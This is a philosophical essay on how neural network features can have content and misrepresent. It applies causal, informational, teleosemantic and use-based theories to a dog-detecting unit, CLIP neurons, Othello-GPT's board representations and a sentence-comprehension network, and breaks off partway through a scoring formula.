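The theory that a state represents whatever causes it has trouble explaining error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a crude version, on which a state means that there is a cat if and only if the presence of a cat causes it every time it occurs. The entry illustrates Jerry Fodor's objection with Joan, who mistakes a small fox for a cat. If foxes sometimes cause the state, then cats don't always cause it, so the theory has to give it a content like *a cat or a small fox is present*. That content is true when Joan sees the fox, so the theory implies that she hasn't made a mistake.

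Fodor called this the disjunction problem. On the crude theory, the dog unit's content is at least as broad as *a dog, a fox, a furry rug or a card reading "dog"*, so it is true whenever any of these is in front of the camera. If somebody discovers that wolves also activate the unit, then its content included wolves all along. Error is impossible, much as it was when we identified content with an activation set, although the content now concerns things in the world rather than just inputs.

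It doesn't help to replace causes with statistical information. The philosopher Fred Dretske defined *indication* so that a state indicates a condition only if the condition obtains and, given the state, its probability is one. A state therefore can't indicate something false. We could relax this and say that the content is whatever the state carries the most information about. But suppose we have 1,000 photographs, 450 of dogs, 50 of foxes and 500 of neither, and the unit is active on exactly the dogs and foxes. The information its activity *r* carries about a property *s* is

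I(s; r) = H(r) − H(r|s),

where H(r) is our uncertainty about the unit's activity and H(r|s) is what remains once we know *s*. Half the photographs activate the unit, so H(r) is 1 bit. If *s* is *dog or fox*, no uncertainty remains, and the unit carries the full 1 bit. If *s* is *dog*, some uncertainty remains about the 550 photographs without dogs, 50 of which activate the unit, and the information is only about 0.76 bits. So the disjunction wins. Any regular mistake has this effect, because including the mistake in the content improves the fit. If we remove the foxes from the collection, the two candidates tie.

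Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, also argue against the view that representing is just carrying information. They imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip what she sees, so that she reaches left for an object on her right. We want to say that her visual system misrepresents where the object is, even though her visual states carry as much information about its location as anyone else's.

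Better experiments can still eliminate some candidates. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, by Pohl, Walker and colleagues, discusses a brain response that seems to track the ripeness of apples. If the ripe apples in the experiment are all red, the response may track colour instead, so the experimenter should include ripe green apples. Similarly, if the dog unit were active on hairless dogs and inactive on furry rugs, *dog-like texture* would be a poor candidate. But this method can't establish that the unit's response to a fox is a mistake, because stronger evidence that foxes activate the unit is also stronger evidence that its content is *dog or fox*.

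A disjunction is sometimes the right description of what activates a unit. One unit in an older classifier, InceptionV1, is active on both cat heads and cars. Goh and colleagues considered whether the two might share some look, such as eyes that resemble headlights. But the optimised images showed a whole cat's head with whiskers and, separately, the chrome and corners of a car, so they concluded that the unit was an "OR(cat, car)". The images are good evidence about what activates the unit, but they aren't yet evidence about its content, because a cat detector that regularly misfires on cars for some unrelated reason could produce the same images.

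We could instead count only the causes that operate under good conditions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* gives the example of a horse that activates a dog representation because of poor lighting or noise. Counting only clear pictures would exclude that horse, but not our fox, which activates the dog unit in perfect light. To exclude the fox, we'd have to define good conditions as those in which only dogs activate the unit, which already assumes that the unit represents dogs.

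Fodor's solution was that foxes activate a dog representation only because dogs do, and not the other way round. If the unit stopped responding to dogs, it would stop responding to foxes too, but it could stop responding to foxes and still respond to dogs. On this theory, the unit's activation is accurate only when a dog is present, so its response to a fox is an error. This dependence is plausible for foxes, which have ears and snouts similar to those of dogs, and researchers could try to test it by retraining the network. It is less plausible for the written word "dog". If writing reaches the unit through separate heads, as Liu and colleagues' results suggest might happen, the unit could still respond to the word after it stopped responding to dogs, and in that case the theory wouldn't count the response to the word as an error.

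### Near and distant causes

A dog activates the unit only through light, a camera sensor, an array of pixel values and the activity of earlier layers. Each stage causes the next, so even if a causal theory could exclude the fox, it would still need a reason to count the dog, rather than the pixels, as what the unit represents.

Dretske's example is a kind of marine bacterium with tiny internal magnets that pull it towards magnetic north. In its habitat, that direction is also down, towards the low-oxygen sediment where it thrives. If someone holds a bar magnet above it, it swims up and dies. The magnets may have misrepresented where the oxygen-free water is, or they may have correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case the bacterium died without misrepresenting anything.

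Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, raise the same difficulty for a network trained to separate photographs with stop signs from photographs without them. They say we know only that the network responds to some very complicated structural property of the pixels, S. Most of the training photographs with stop signs had S, and most of the others didn't. Suppose somebody alters a few pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, and the network changes its answer. The new answer is a misclassification, as people call it, only if the network was detecting stop signs. If it was detecting S, we have just learned more about which photographs have S.

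Cappelen and Dever think that facts outside the network determine its content, and they argue against replacing talk of content with talk of reliable evidence. They don't conclude that the network represents S. But S shows how attractive a similar candidate, *pixel pattern of type P*, can look. P is defined as whatever activates the dog unit, so the accordant possibilities for this candidate are all those in which the unit receives such a pattern, whether from a dog, a rug or a random number generator. With this content, the unit could be wrong only if the hardware failed.

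Dretske thought that learning could make a state represent its distant cause rather than the nearby stimuli that activate it. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, there is no fixed list of nearby stimuli for its state to represent. Dretske saw that already having several ways is not enough, because the state could still represent the disjunction of the nearby stimuli involved in all of them. So the fact that a photograph, a drawing or a written word can activate CLIP's Spider-Man neuron doesn't show that the neuron represents Spider-Man. CLIP could acquire new ways to detect him during training, but a network with fixed weights can't. This would imply that a dog unit could represent dogs until training ended and pixel patterns afterwards, which would be strange.

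### What training selected the unit for

Natural selection preserved hearts because they pumped blood, so pumping blood is the function even of a heart that has stopped. Teleosemantic theories explain content with functions of this kind. If a state's function is to indicate dogs, it misrepresents when it occurs without a dog, just as a heart malfunctions when it doesn't pump.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue written for interpretability researchers, applies the idea to neural networks. Training might optimise a direction to be active exactly when horses are present, but only partly succeed. The direction might then also be active on a cow at night. A researcher who looked only at the trained network might call the direction polysemantic, when it actually represents horses and is sometimes wrong. To tell the difference, she would have to examine what training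 rewarded. Many teleosemantic theorists allow learning, as well as evolution, to create functions, so training may do so even though it doesn't breed a population of rival networks.

Suppose the dog unit belongs to a classifier trained on photographs in which people had labelled the foxes "fox". Training penalised the answer "dog" for foxes, but the classifier still sometimes gives it. The leading teleosemantic theories disagree about what the unit represents in this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why using the example of a frog that darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things.

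Ruth Millikan's theory concerns the *consumer* of a representation, the system that responds to it. The frog's consumer is its prey-catching mechanism. This mechanism has fed frogs because the things they snapped at were often food, so the frog's state means that there is food. In our classifier, the consumer is the layers after the dog unit. When the unit was active, these layers produced correct answers because there was usually a dog in the photograph. The accordant possibilities are therefore those with a dog in front of the camera, and the unit's responses to the fox, the rug and the card are all errors.

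Karen Neander's theory concerns the causes that a system was selected to respond to. Natural selection can't have selected the frog's eye for responding to nutritional value, because nutritional value has no effect on the eye. The eye responds to things that are small, dark and moving. Likewise, the dog unit responds to a dog's visible shape and surface, not to its ancestry. The accordant possibilities are therefore those containing something that *looks* like a dog in the relevant ways, including a good model of a dog and perhaps some foxes. The unit can still be wrong, for example if it responds to a card with three letters on it, which doesn't look like a dog. The theory also answers the problem of near causes, because training made the unit respond to certain pixel patterns as a means of responding to things that look like dogs, not the other way round.

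Nicholas Shea's theory determines content by the information that explains how a system performs a task stabilised by selection or learning. The dog unit's correlation with dogs explains how the classifier labels dogs correctly, but its correlation with foxes explains none of the classifier's successes, because "dog" was the wrong label for foxes. So on Shea's theory, as on Millikan's, the unit's content is *dog*, and its response to a fox is an error.

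The result is less clear if the training photographs contained no foxes. Then "dog" and "dog or fox" were true of the same photographs, and training never penalised activity on a fox. A defender of Millikan can say that foxes contributed to none of the successes, so the content shouldn't include them. But if the photographs also contained no papillons, the same reasoning would exclude papillons, which are dogs. Manolo Martínez's proposal about the frog may help. He thinks the frog's state represents the natural kind that explains why certain properties regularly occur together. Dogs form such a kind, which includes papillons but not foxes, so on his proposal the content can include breeds that were missing from the training photographs.

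CLIP raises a further problem, because its training rewarded matches between pictures and captions. People who post a picture of a card reading "dog" presumably often mention dogs in the caption. If so, the dog neuron's response to such cards helped CLIP match them to their captions, and the neuron's most plausible content is something like *this picture has to do with dogs*, which makes the card accordant. Goh and colleagues interpret the neurons similarly, comparing them to topic features in language models. This reading would also change our diagnosis of the meerkat. The neurons that respond to "iPod" may have correctly represented that the picture had to do with iPods. CLIP's answer was wrong only because the user wanted to know what object was in the picture.

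A commenter on the dialogue rejects functions altogether and explains error in terms of predictions. On this view, someone who takes a cow for a horse at night is mistaken if this leads her to expect a horse when she turns on a flashlight. That works for observers who have expectations about what they'll see next, but the dog unit mainly affects which label the classifier gives, and a label can be wrong only if it already has content.

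### A network with no history

Donald Davidson imagined that an accidental collision of particles produces Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. Swampman would talk like Davidson, and Davidson's friends wouldn't notice the difference. But no selection or learning shaped Swampman's brain, so on a standard teleosemantic theory his states have no content, which most people find hard to believe.

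Suppose a random number generator happened to produce a file identical, bit for bit, to the trained classifier. The two files would give the same answer for every photograph, but the random one would not share the classifier's history, as an ordinary copy does because somebody made it from the original. The unit in the trained network would misrepresent the fox, while the matching unit in the random one would represent nothing and so make no mistake.

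Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition about Swampman is false, just as it was once natural but false to think that something other than H₂O could be water. David Papineau argues that teleosemantics is a theory of what representation is in the actual world, which contains no Swampman. Shea agrees that Swampman would have no settled content at first but thinks he could acquire it by learning from feedback. If the random network's weights are fixed unless it is trained further, Shea's reply would apply to it only after that training.

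No experiment on the network alone could distinguish the two files, so if teleosemantics is right, researchers can't determine a unit's content without knowing about the training data and the objective, which developers often keep private.

### What people use the unit for

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes basing functions on use instead of history. A system has a *deployment function* to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A component gets its function from what it contributes to the system's function, even if the users know nothing about the component. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, so forming plates was a function of the minerals.

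If people use our classifier to find photographs of dogs, the dog unit contributes by carrying information about dogs. The accordant possibilities are those with a dog in front of the camera, and activity on a fox is an error. If a farmer uses the same classifier to protect her hens from anything like a dog, the unit contributes by carrying information about dogs and foxes, so a fox is accordant. For someone searching for pictures connected with dogs, even the card may be accordant. Error is possible in each case, but whether the same activity on the same photograph is an error can depend on what the classifier is used for.

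This account can accommodate the random network, because the network's units acquire content as soon as people use it. The abstract also argues that deployment functions suit interpretability researchers, who usually want to explain how a system performs its present tasks, not how it came to exist. That argument is reasonable for some research, but the users' standards can't establish whether a unit is wrong by the network's own standards. The dialogue compares a language model's false sentence to one in Wikipedia, which misrepresents only through its readers.

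The account also has trouble with components that make a system fail. Suppressing CLIP's word heads lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 1%, so when people use CLIP only to recognise objects, the heads seem to have little or no content. Yet when CLIP labels a cat with "Goose" written across it as a goose, the obvious explanation is that some of its components have registered the word. A defender could say that the heads get their content from other uses of CLIP in which reading matters, but the explanation of the mislabelled cat doesn't seem to depend on whether anyone has used CLIP in those ways.

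Appealing to how a unit is used also does not always settle whether it represents a near cause or a distant one. The dog unit helps users find dogs by carrying information about dogs. It carries that information by responding to fur and ears, and it responds to those by responding to pixels. All three descriptions fit the formula for a component's function.

### Harding's three tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three conditions that many philosophers accept into tests researchers can run, without choosing a theory of content. Her examples are language models, but the tests apply equally well to images. Let *h* be the activations of some part of a network, and let Z be a property of the inputs, such as whether a photograph shows a dog.

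The activations *h* must carry information about Z. To test this, the researcher trains a probe *g* to predict Z from *h*. The probe's average cross-entropy can't be lower than the uncertainty about Z that remains given *h*, so a successful probe sets a minimum on how much information *h* carries about Z.

**Use.** The network must use that information to perform its task. The researcher applies an *ablate* intervention, *a*, which makes the probe less certain, so that

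H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)),

while leaving other information in the activations alone. This has to hold for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for how the later layers decode *h*. If the output then gets worse, the network was using the information. For the dog unit, we could fix its value at a point where the probe can't tell whether there is a dog.

It must be possible for an activation to misrepresent Z. Harding's *correct* intervention tests for this in the same way as the earlier example of singular and plural subjects. The researcher takes an activation from which the probe decodes the wrong value of Z, changes it, and checks whether the output improves. With a picture of the furry rug, she would lower the dog unit's value and check whether the classifier stopped labeling the picture "dog".

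These tests are more demanding than a correlation, and they count against *pixel pattern of type P*. That candidate would easily pass the first two tests, but it fails the third because the unit is never active without such a pattern, so there is no error for the intervention to correct. A slightly different candidate, *pixel pattern typical of photographs of dogs*, can pass all three, because the rug may activate the unit without having that pattern.

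*Dog or fox* can also meet Harding's conditions. A probe for it would do better than a probe for *dog*, the same ablation would remove the information about both contents, and the response to the rug would still be an error to correct. Harding also leaves open which probes can plausibly stand in for the later layers, and she doesn't present her conditions as necessary and sufficient for representation.

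The fox can break the tie only once the researcher has chosen how to score the classifier's outputs. In Harding's framework, a task consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is, and the researcher has to supply both. Suppose she lowers the unit's value on a photograph of a fox, and the classifier's answer changes from "dog" to "fox". The answer has improved if she takes the measure from the training labels, and the hypothesis that the unit had misrepresented the fox as a dog explains why. But if she takes the measure from the farmer, who wants an alarm for both dogs and foxes, the same intervention could silence an alarm that should have sounded.

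## Board squares in a network that plays Othello

The dog unit's response to a fox was hard to classify because nothing in the photograph determined which answer the classifier should give. In Othello, by contrast, the moves so far determine the position, and the rules determine which moves are legal next. If a feature represents what is on a particular square, anyone can check whether it is right by replaying the game.

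Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing them on an 8 × 8 board. The board starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Discs never leave the board, but they can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

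### The original experiments

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and it received no other information about the board or the rules. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller set of human games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the second version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues retrained the model without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of the possible games.

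Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations of a single layer. Linear probes, which compute one weighted sum for each label, were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time on the network's best layer, compared with about a quarter of the time on the untrained network. The team concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

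To test whether the model used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They chose squares where this change would alter the set of legal moves. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing legal moves and included illegal ones as errors. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

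### "Mine" and "yours"

Less than a year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned the conclusion about nonlinearity. They relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes reached an accuracy of 99.6% with these labels, but never exceeded about 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

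The difference makes sense if the activations store whether a disc belongs to the player about to move and, separately, whose turn it is. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and black is about to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is about to move. No weighted sum of the two stored values separates black discs from white ones in all four combinations, so a linear probe for "black" fails. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two values correctly.

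The new labels also made the interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues could make the model's predictions fit a board on which a square was "mine" just by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. They could also "erase" a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

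More recent work has confirmed these results. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, again obtained 99% accuracy with linear probes, and their interventions left almost no errors even when they changed several squares at once. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the same games. Trained on all the random games, each model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard could also map the models' internal representations onto one another with high similarity. They consider this stronger evidence than probing that the models represent the board, but the models could also resemble one another because they share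 some other way of predicting moves.

### A board with three squares

If we ignore which positions legal play can reach, a board with three squares, each mine, yours or empty, has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 configurations. "Square 1 is mine" fixes one square and leaves the other two open, so it is true in 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 of them. If a feature has this content, those 9 are its accordant possibilities and the other 18 are non-accordant. The full 64-square board has 3⁶⁴ configurations, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰. That is too many to write down, but it is clear what the list would contain, whereas no such list exists for the ways a dog might be in front of a camera.

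If we describe the three squares by colour, there are again 27 configurations, but we can't tell in which of them "square 1 is mine" is true until we know whose turn it is.

| Square 1 | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| black disc | 9 configurations, all accordant | 9 configurations, none accordant |
| white disc | 9 configurations, none accordant | 9 configurations, all accordant |
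| empty | 9 configurations, none accordant | 9 configurations, none accordant |

The content is therefore a set of centred possibilities, each centred on a player in a game. Of the 54 such possibilities, 18 accord with the content. If the discs stay where they are and the turn passes from black to white, a black disc on square 1 stops being "mine". Selecting every coloured board with a disc on square 1 would lose the information about whose disc it is, much as leaving out the centre lost the location of Jackson's cat. "Square 1 is empty" doesn't depend on the player, since it selects the same nine coloured boards whoever is about to move.

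The model also probably could not represent *black* in the ordinary sense. The lists of moves contain no colours, so the training data would have been the same if the players had always swapped colours. The nearest content it could represent is *belongs to the player who moved first*.

The label "mine" also has another possible meaning close to the intended one. Nanda and colleagues assigned the labels by alternating between the players from one move to the next, but a player with no legal move has to pass, and the move lists don't mark passes. After a pass, *belongs to the player about to move* and *belongs to the player whose turn it would be if nobody had passed* pick out different discs. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that the model predicted a legal move in 99.94% of all positions and in 98.67% of those that followed a pass, so its predictions usually fit the player who is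 actually about to move. Researchers would have to test the square directions on positions that follow a pass to find out whether they fit that player too.

Another rival content is about the list of moves, for example *these moves leave square 1 mine*. In legal games this is true exactly when square 1 is mine. Nanda and colleagues showed that the "empty" direction is nearly the opposite of what the first layer adds when a square's token has appeared in the list, so "empty" might only mean *nobody has played this token*. "Mine" has no equivalent this simple, because it depends on which discs have been flipped.

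Boards that no legal game can reach provide some evidence, though not proof, that the 64 square features are about the board rather than the list of moves. If the features were about the list of moves, no legal list would make all of them true together on such a board. Yet the model's predictions fit the moves that would be legal there. A defender of the rival view could reply that the legality of any one move depends on only a few squares, and that the states of those squares might occur together in some legal game.

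Error is easy to define. If the "mine" direction for A4 has the highest value but the disc on A4 is the opponent's, the feature is wrong. Such errors occur without intervention, and they become more common towards the end of the game, as the probes become less accurate. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability the model gives to illegal moves also grows, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Mistaken squares might explain some of those illegal moves. To test this, a researcher could use Harding's *correct* intervention on the wrong squares and see whether the illegal predictions disappear. The interventions above did the reverse and replaced right values with wrong ones.

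When Li and colleagues changed a square in one layer, the next layer tended to change it back, so they had to repeat the change in later layers. Geiger and colleagues suggested that a response might count as a mistake if a larger system treats it as something to correct, and this looks like a simple case. But later layers may just be receiving the same information again by another route.

If a list contains an illegal move, the rules don't determine a board, so "A4 is mine" may be neither true nor false, in which case the definition of error doesn't apply. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of violation, such as playing on an occupied square.

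### Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether the activations of language models have truth conditions. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them, often using Othello-GPT as an example. They apply the conditions to whole models, but some of them are harder to apply to a single feature, such as the "mine" direction for A4.

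A representation has to carry information about the world. The direction does this very well, unless we follow Dretske in requiring certainty. Goldstein and Levinstein mention weaker definitions, which require only that the activation raise the probability that the disc is "mine".

To have content, a feature must also affect what the system does. Jerry Fodor required this to rule out states that merely accompany the real causes of behaviour. The interventions are good evidence that the square directions meet this requirement. But the researchers chose changes that would alter the legal moves, so the evidence is weaker for discs that don't affect the next move. A probe can read the state of those discs, but we don't know whether the model uses it.

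Fodor also required that representations interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. An Othello player might reason that she can play on a square because it is empty, the next square along the diagonal holds her opponent's disc, and the one after that holds her own. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found neurons that respond to combinations like this. They approximated each neuron with a short decision tree whose inputs were mostly the states of squares, and for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained at least 70% of the variation in the neuron's activity. A square's state therefore seems to act as a premise in something like an inference. Goldstein and Levinstein are cautious because the rules of Othello resemble a grammar that permits some sequences and forbids others. They doubt that following such rules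 shows the kind of causal understanding of physical processes that people mean when they talk about world models.

Structural theories require the relations among representations to mirror the relations among the things they represent. The directions for all 64 squares can do this together, though a single direction can't. Lee and colleagues recovered a vector for each square and found that the vectors formed a curved surface that showed the board's rows and columns. But structure can't determine which square a direction represents. Rotating the board by 180 degrees turns every legal game into another legal game, so A1 and H8 play the same role in the structure. A direction represents A1 rather than H8 only because it responds to the token that people write as "A1". *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts this naming convention among the principles that connect the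 model to the game.

Finally, the representation has to come from a process of selection, and Goldstein and Levinstein think training counts. Training rewarded Othello-GPT for predicting legal moves, and tracking the squares helps with that. On a theory like Shea's, the representation's correlation with the state of A4 explains the model's success, so its content is that A4 is mine. But training never directly rewarded representing the board correctly, and the best prediction is the same for any two boards that allow the same next moves.

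The direction meets the conditions well overall, but two of them apply to it only as part of a larger system. Someone who accepts structural theories or Fodor's second requirement should probably say that the direction has truth conditions because of its relations to the other square directions and to the neurons that use them.

### Many local rules and no board

A sceptic could accept all of these results and still deny that the model represents the board. Perhaps it has only a large collection of rules that each work in one small area. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron, reported in earlier work, in an early layer that responds when a player has just moved at A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". That is often right, because a move at A4 often traps discs on B4 and C4. But if the far end has no disc of the right colour, nothing changes colour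 and the rule is wrong.

The square features could still have content whether the model works out the board with one algorithm or a thousand rules, because that difference concerns how the features get their values. The rule's output is a claim about particular squares, and other rules can correct it. Similarly, I might recognise a friend by her voice, her coat or her walk, without a single method that covers every case, and still have one belief about who is at the door. Othello-GPT may also have some general method, since Singh and colleagues mention evidence of circuits that update ownership across moves and don't fit their rules.

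The objection is more serious if the rules go straight from the list of moves to the legal moves without using the board. Nanda and colleagues found signs of this. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes predicted the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly, and this became more common towards the end. But interventions on squares worked in the second half of the game too, leaving 0.112 errors compared with 1.988. The model probably computes its predictions in more than one way, and at least one of them uses the board features.

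Experiments by Singh and colleagues support the same conclusion. They switched off the neurons that responded to one pattern that makes a move legal. Away from the centre of the board, the probability of that move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with the pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The model could still predict the move most of the time, so Singh and colleagues infer that they had missed some of the mechanisms.

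Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give the sceptic a different kind of evidence. They adapt a model to small new tasks in which the right answer depends only on the board, and test it on other lists of moves. If the model has learned to use the board, it should give the same answer for two lists that lead to the same board, and often different answers for lists that lead to different boards. They found that models trained on Othello were instead biased towards the set of legal next moves, so they tended to give similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves.

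This is a reason to doubt that the board organises everything the model learns, but a weaker reason to doubt that a square direction has truth conditions, since a feature can affect the model's current predictions without guiding how it adapts to a new task. The case for truth conditions is also weaker for the version of Othello-GPT trained on human games. Cao and colleagues cite a finding that this version can predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. If its predictions depend on the moves that led to the board as well as the board itself, *A4 is mine* leaves out something that affects them.

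### What the probe contributes

Another worry is that the content comes from the probe rather than the model. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine that Othello-GPT's activations only record the list of moves. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training, compute the board from that list and report every square correctly, even though the model did not represent the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same worry about the original nonlinear probes.

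The untrained network is a partial check, because the same nonlinear probes failed on it. Linear probes are a better check, because a weighted sum is too simple to work out all the flips in a game. But a high score can still be misleading if the label is easy to predict from the moves. Garg found that one can predict the state of a square with about 80% accuracy without working out any flips, using facts such as whether anyone has played there, who did and how long ago. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99%, which is 92% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. The linear probe for "black" and "white" scored only 74%, so it gives no evidence that the model keeps track of flips. A better method of guessing the flips from the list of moves would raise the 80% baseline, but it would have to be very good to explain the 99%.

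The probe probably doesn't compute the board, but the researcher still chooses the labels. Nanda and colleagues warn about "projecting our preconceptions", since *black* seemed the obvious label but turned out to be the wrong one. Interventions don't automatically expose such a mistake. When black is about to move, making a disc black and making it "mine" (the colour of the player about to move) are the same change, so a successful intervention supports both descriptions. The original method could adjust the activations differently depending on whose turn it was. The evidence for "mine" is that a single direction works for both players, making a disc black on black's turn and white on white's.

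The choice of probe also affects the boundaries of the content. For each square, the probe computes three scores and picks the highest, which avoids the arbitrary threshold that was a problem for the toy unit. But neurons in later layers needn't make the same comparison, so when an activation is close to the boundary between "mine" and "yours", the probe's classification may not match how the model uses the activation.

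Lee and colleagues suggest that the 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares, may be built from more basic representations. They trained a probe that combines a vector for the square with a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and it matched the linear probe's accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters. If the model works this way, *A4 is mine* has parts like those of a sentence. One vector contributes the square, as a name would, another contributes ownership, as a predicate would, and only the combination is true or false.

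The factored probe is open to the same worry as the others, because Lee and colleagues built the division between squares and ownership into it before training. With a separate dimension for every square, it can be just the linear probe in another form, and their smaller version only reduced the dimensions for squares from 64 to 52. The visible rows and columns are better evidence that the model's own representation has parts, since the basic version of the probe had no built-in information about which squares were neighbours.

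## A network trained to output sets of possible situations

With Othello-GPT, researchers had to guess what the activations represented and then test the guess. Cognitive scientists have also built networks whose outputs they can interpret without guessing, because the training target for each sentence encodes the situations in which the sentence is true.

Stefan Frank, Pim Haselager and Iris van Rooij published a model of this kind in 2009, and later researchers have built on it. *Sentence Comprehension as Mental Simulation* (Frank and Vigliocco, 2011) describes the model's "microworld", which has three inhabitants (Charlie, Heidi and Sophia), four locations, and a few games and toys. Each state of this world determines which of 44 atomic situations hold, such as Heidi playing chess or Charlie being in the playground. Some combinations are impossible, since each person is in exactly one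 place at a time, and others are unlikely. An algorithm samples 25,000 states that follow these rules, and each atomic situation gets a vector that reflects the states in which it holds. The network reads a sentence word by word and has to output the vector for the situation the sentence describes. The model's 40-word vocabulary can form 13,556 sentences.

*Robust Semantic Systematicity and Distributed Representations in a Connectionist Model* (Frank and Haselager, 2006) adopts Robert Hadley's requirement that the representation of a sentence constrain the set of situations that could make the sentence true. The vectors are supposed to meet this requirement, which is close to Jackson's criterion.

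### One coordinate for each situation

The idea is easiest to see in a later version with a simpler code, *Distributional Formal Semantics* (Venhuizen, Hendriks and colleagues, 2021). It assigns each coordinate of a vector to one complete state of a small world and treats each state as a possible world. The vector for a proposition has a 1 for every state where the proposition is true and a 0 for every other state.

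Take again the town where both the bridge and the tunnel are open in w₁, only the bridge in w₂, only the tunnel in w₃ and neither in w₄. Let p be "the bridge is open", which gives p = (1,1,0,0), and let q be "the tunnel is open", which gives q = (1,0,1,0). To get "p and q", we multiply the two vectors one coordinate at a time:

(1×1, 1×0, 0×1, 0×0) = (1,0,0,0)

That is correct, because both are open only in w₁. Subtracting each coordinate from 1 gives negation, so "the bridge is closed" is (0,0,1,1). If the four situations are equally likely, the average of a vector's coordinates is the probability of the proposition, which is 1/2 for p and 1/4 for "p and q".

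| Sentence | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is open | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The tunnel is open | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are open | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Something is open | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The bridge is closed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is the network's whole output for one sentence, and it picks out a set of possibilities. Each column shows the behaviour of one output unit. The unit for w₂ is active after "The bridge is open" and "Something is open" and inactive after the other three, so its activation set consists of the sentences that are true in w₂. Only the whole vector for a sentence divides possibilities, which is the kind of division Jackson describes.

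The unit for w₂ does contribute to the content of the vector. If an output means that the actual situation is one of those with a 1, then a 0 for w₂ rules out w₂, while a 1 rules nothing out. Only inactive units narrow the possibilities, so researchers who interpret a unit by collecting the inputs that activate it would miss the cases in which it does this.

They would also probably call the unit polysemantic. In one state of Venhuizen and colleagues' world, Mike might enter the bar, Elli might order cola and the waiter might arrive. The unit for that state should be active on sentences about any of these events, and on sentences denying many other things. Nothing in those sentences would suggest that the unit stands for exactly one possibility.

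Unlike a single unit, the direction (1,1,0,0) marks out the situations in which the bridge is open. We can measure how strongly an output supports the claim that the bridge is open by the share of its total activity that falls in the first two coordinates. The share is 1 for "Both are open", a half for "The tunnel is open" and 0 for "The bridge is closed". Frank and Haselager use the same ratio to interpret their network's outputs, and call it a belief value. The value still sorts sentences, but the direction's coordinates specify a set of possible situations. So if features can be directions, a feature in such a network can have truth conditions.

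Here, unlike in Othello, whether an output is true is separate from whether it is a mistake. If someone types "The bridge is open" when the bridge is closed, the network should still output (1,1,0,0). Its content is false, but the network has made no mistake, because its task is to interpret the sentence. Outputting (1,0,1,0) would be a mistake, even if the tunnel happened to be open. These outputs are designed to fit sentences, unlike beliefs, which Jackson described as designed to fit the facts.

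### Sentences the network has not seen

A network could produce all the right vectors by memorising one for each sentence. Venhuizen and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network, which combines each new word with a copy of its own previous hidden activity. It had 30 input units (one per word), 120 hidden units and 150 output units, and learned 278 sentences. To score it, they compared the probability of the right proposition *a* given the output *b* with its probability beforehand:

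score = (P(a|b) − P(a)) / (1 − P(a)) if the output raises the probability of *a*, and (P(a|b) − P(a)) / P(a) otherwise.

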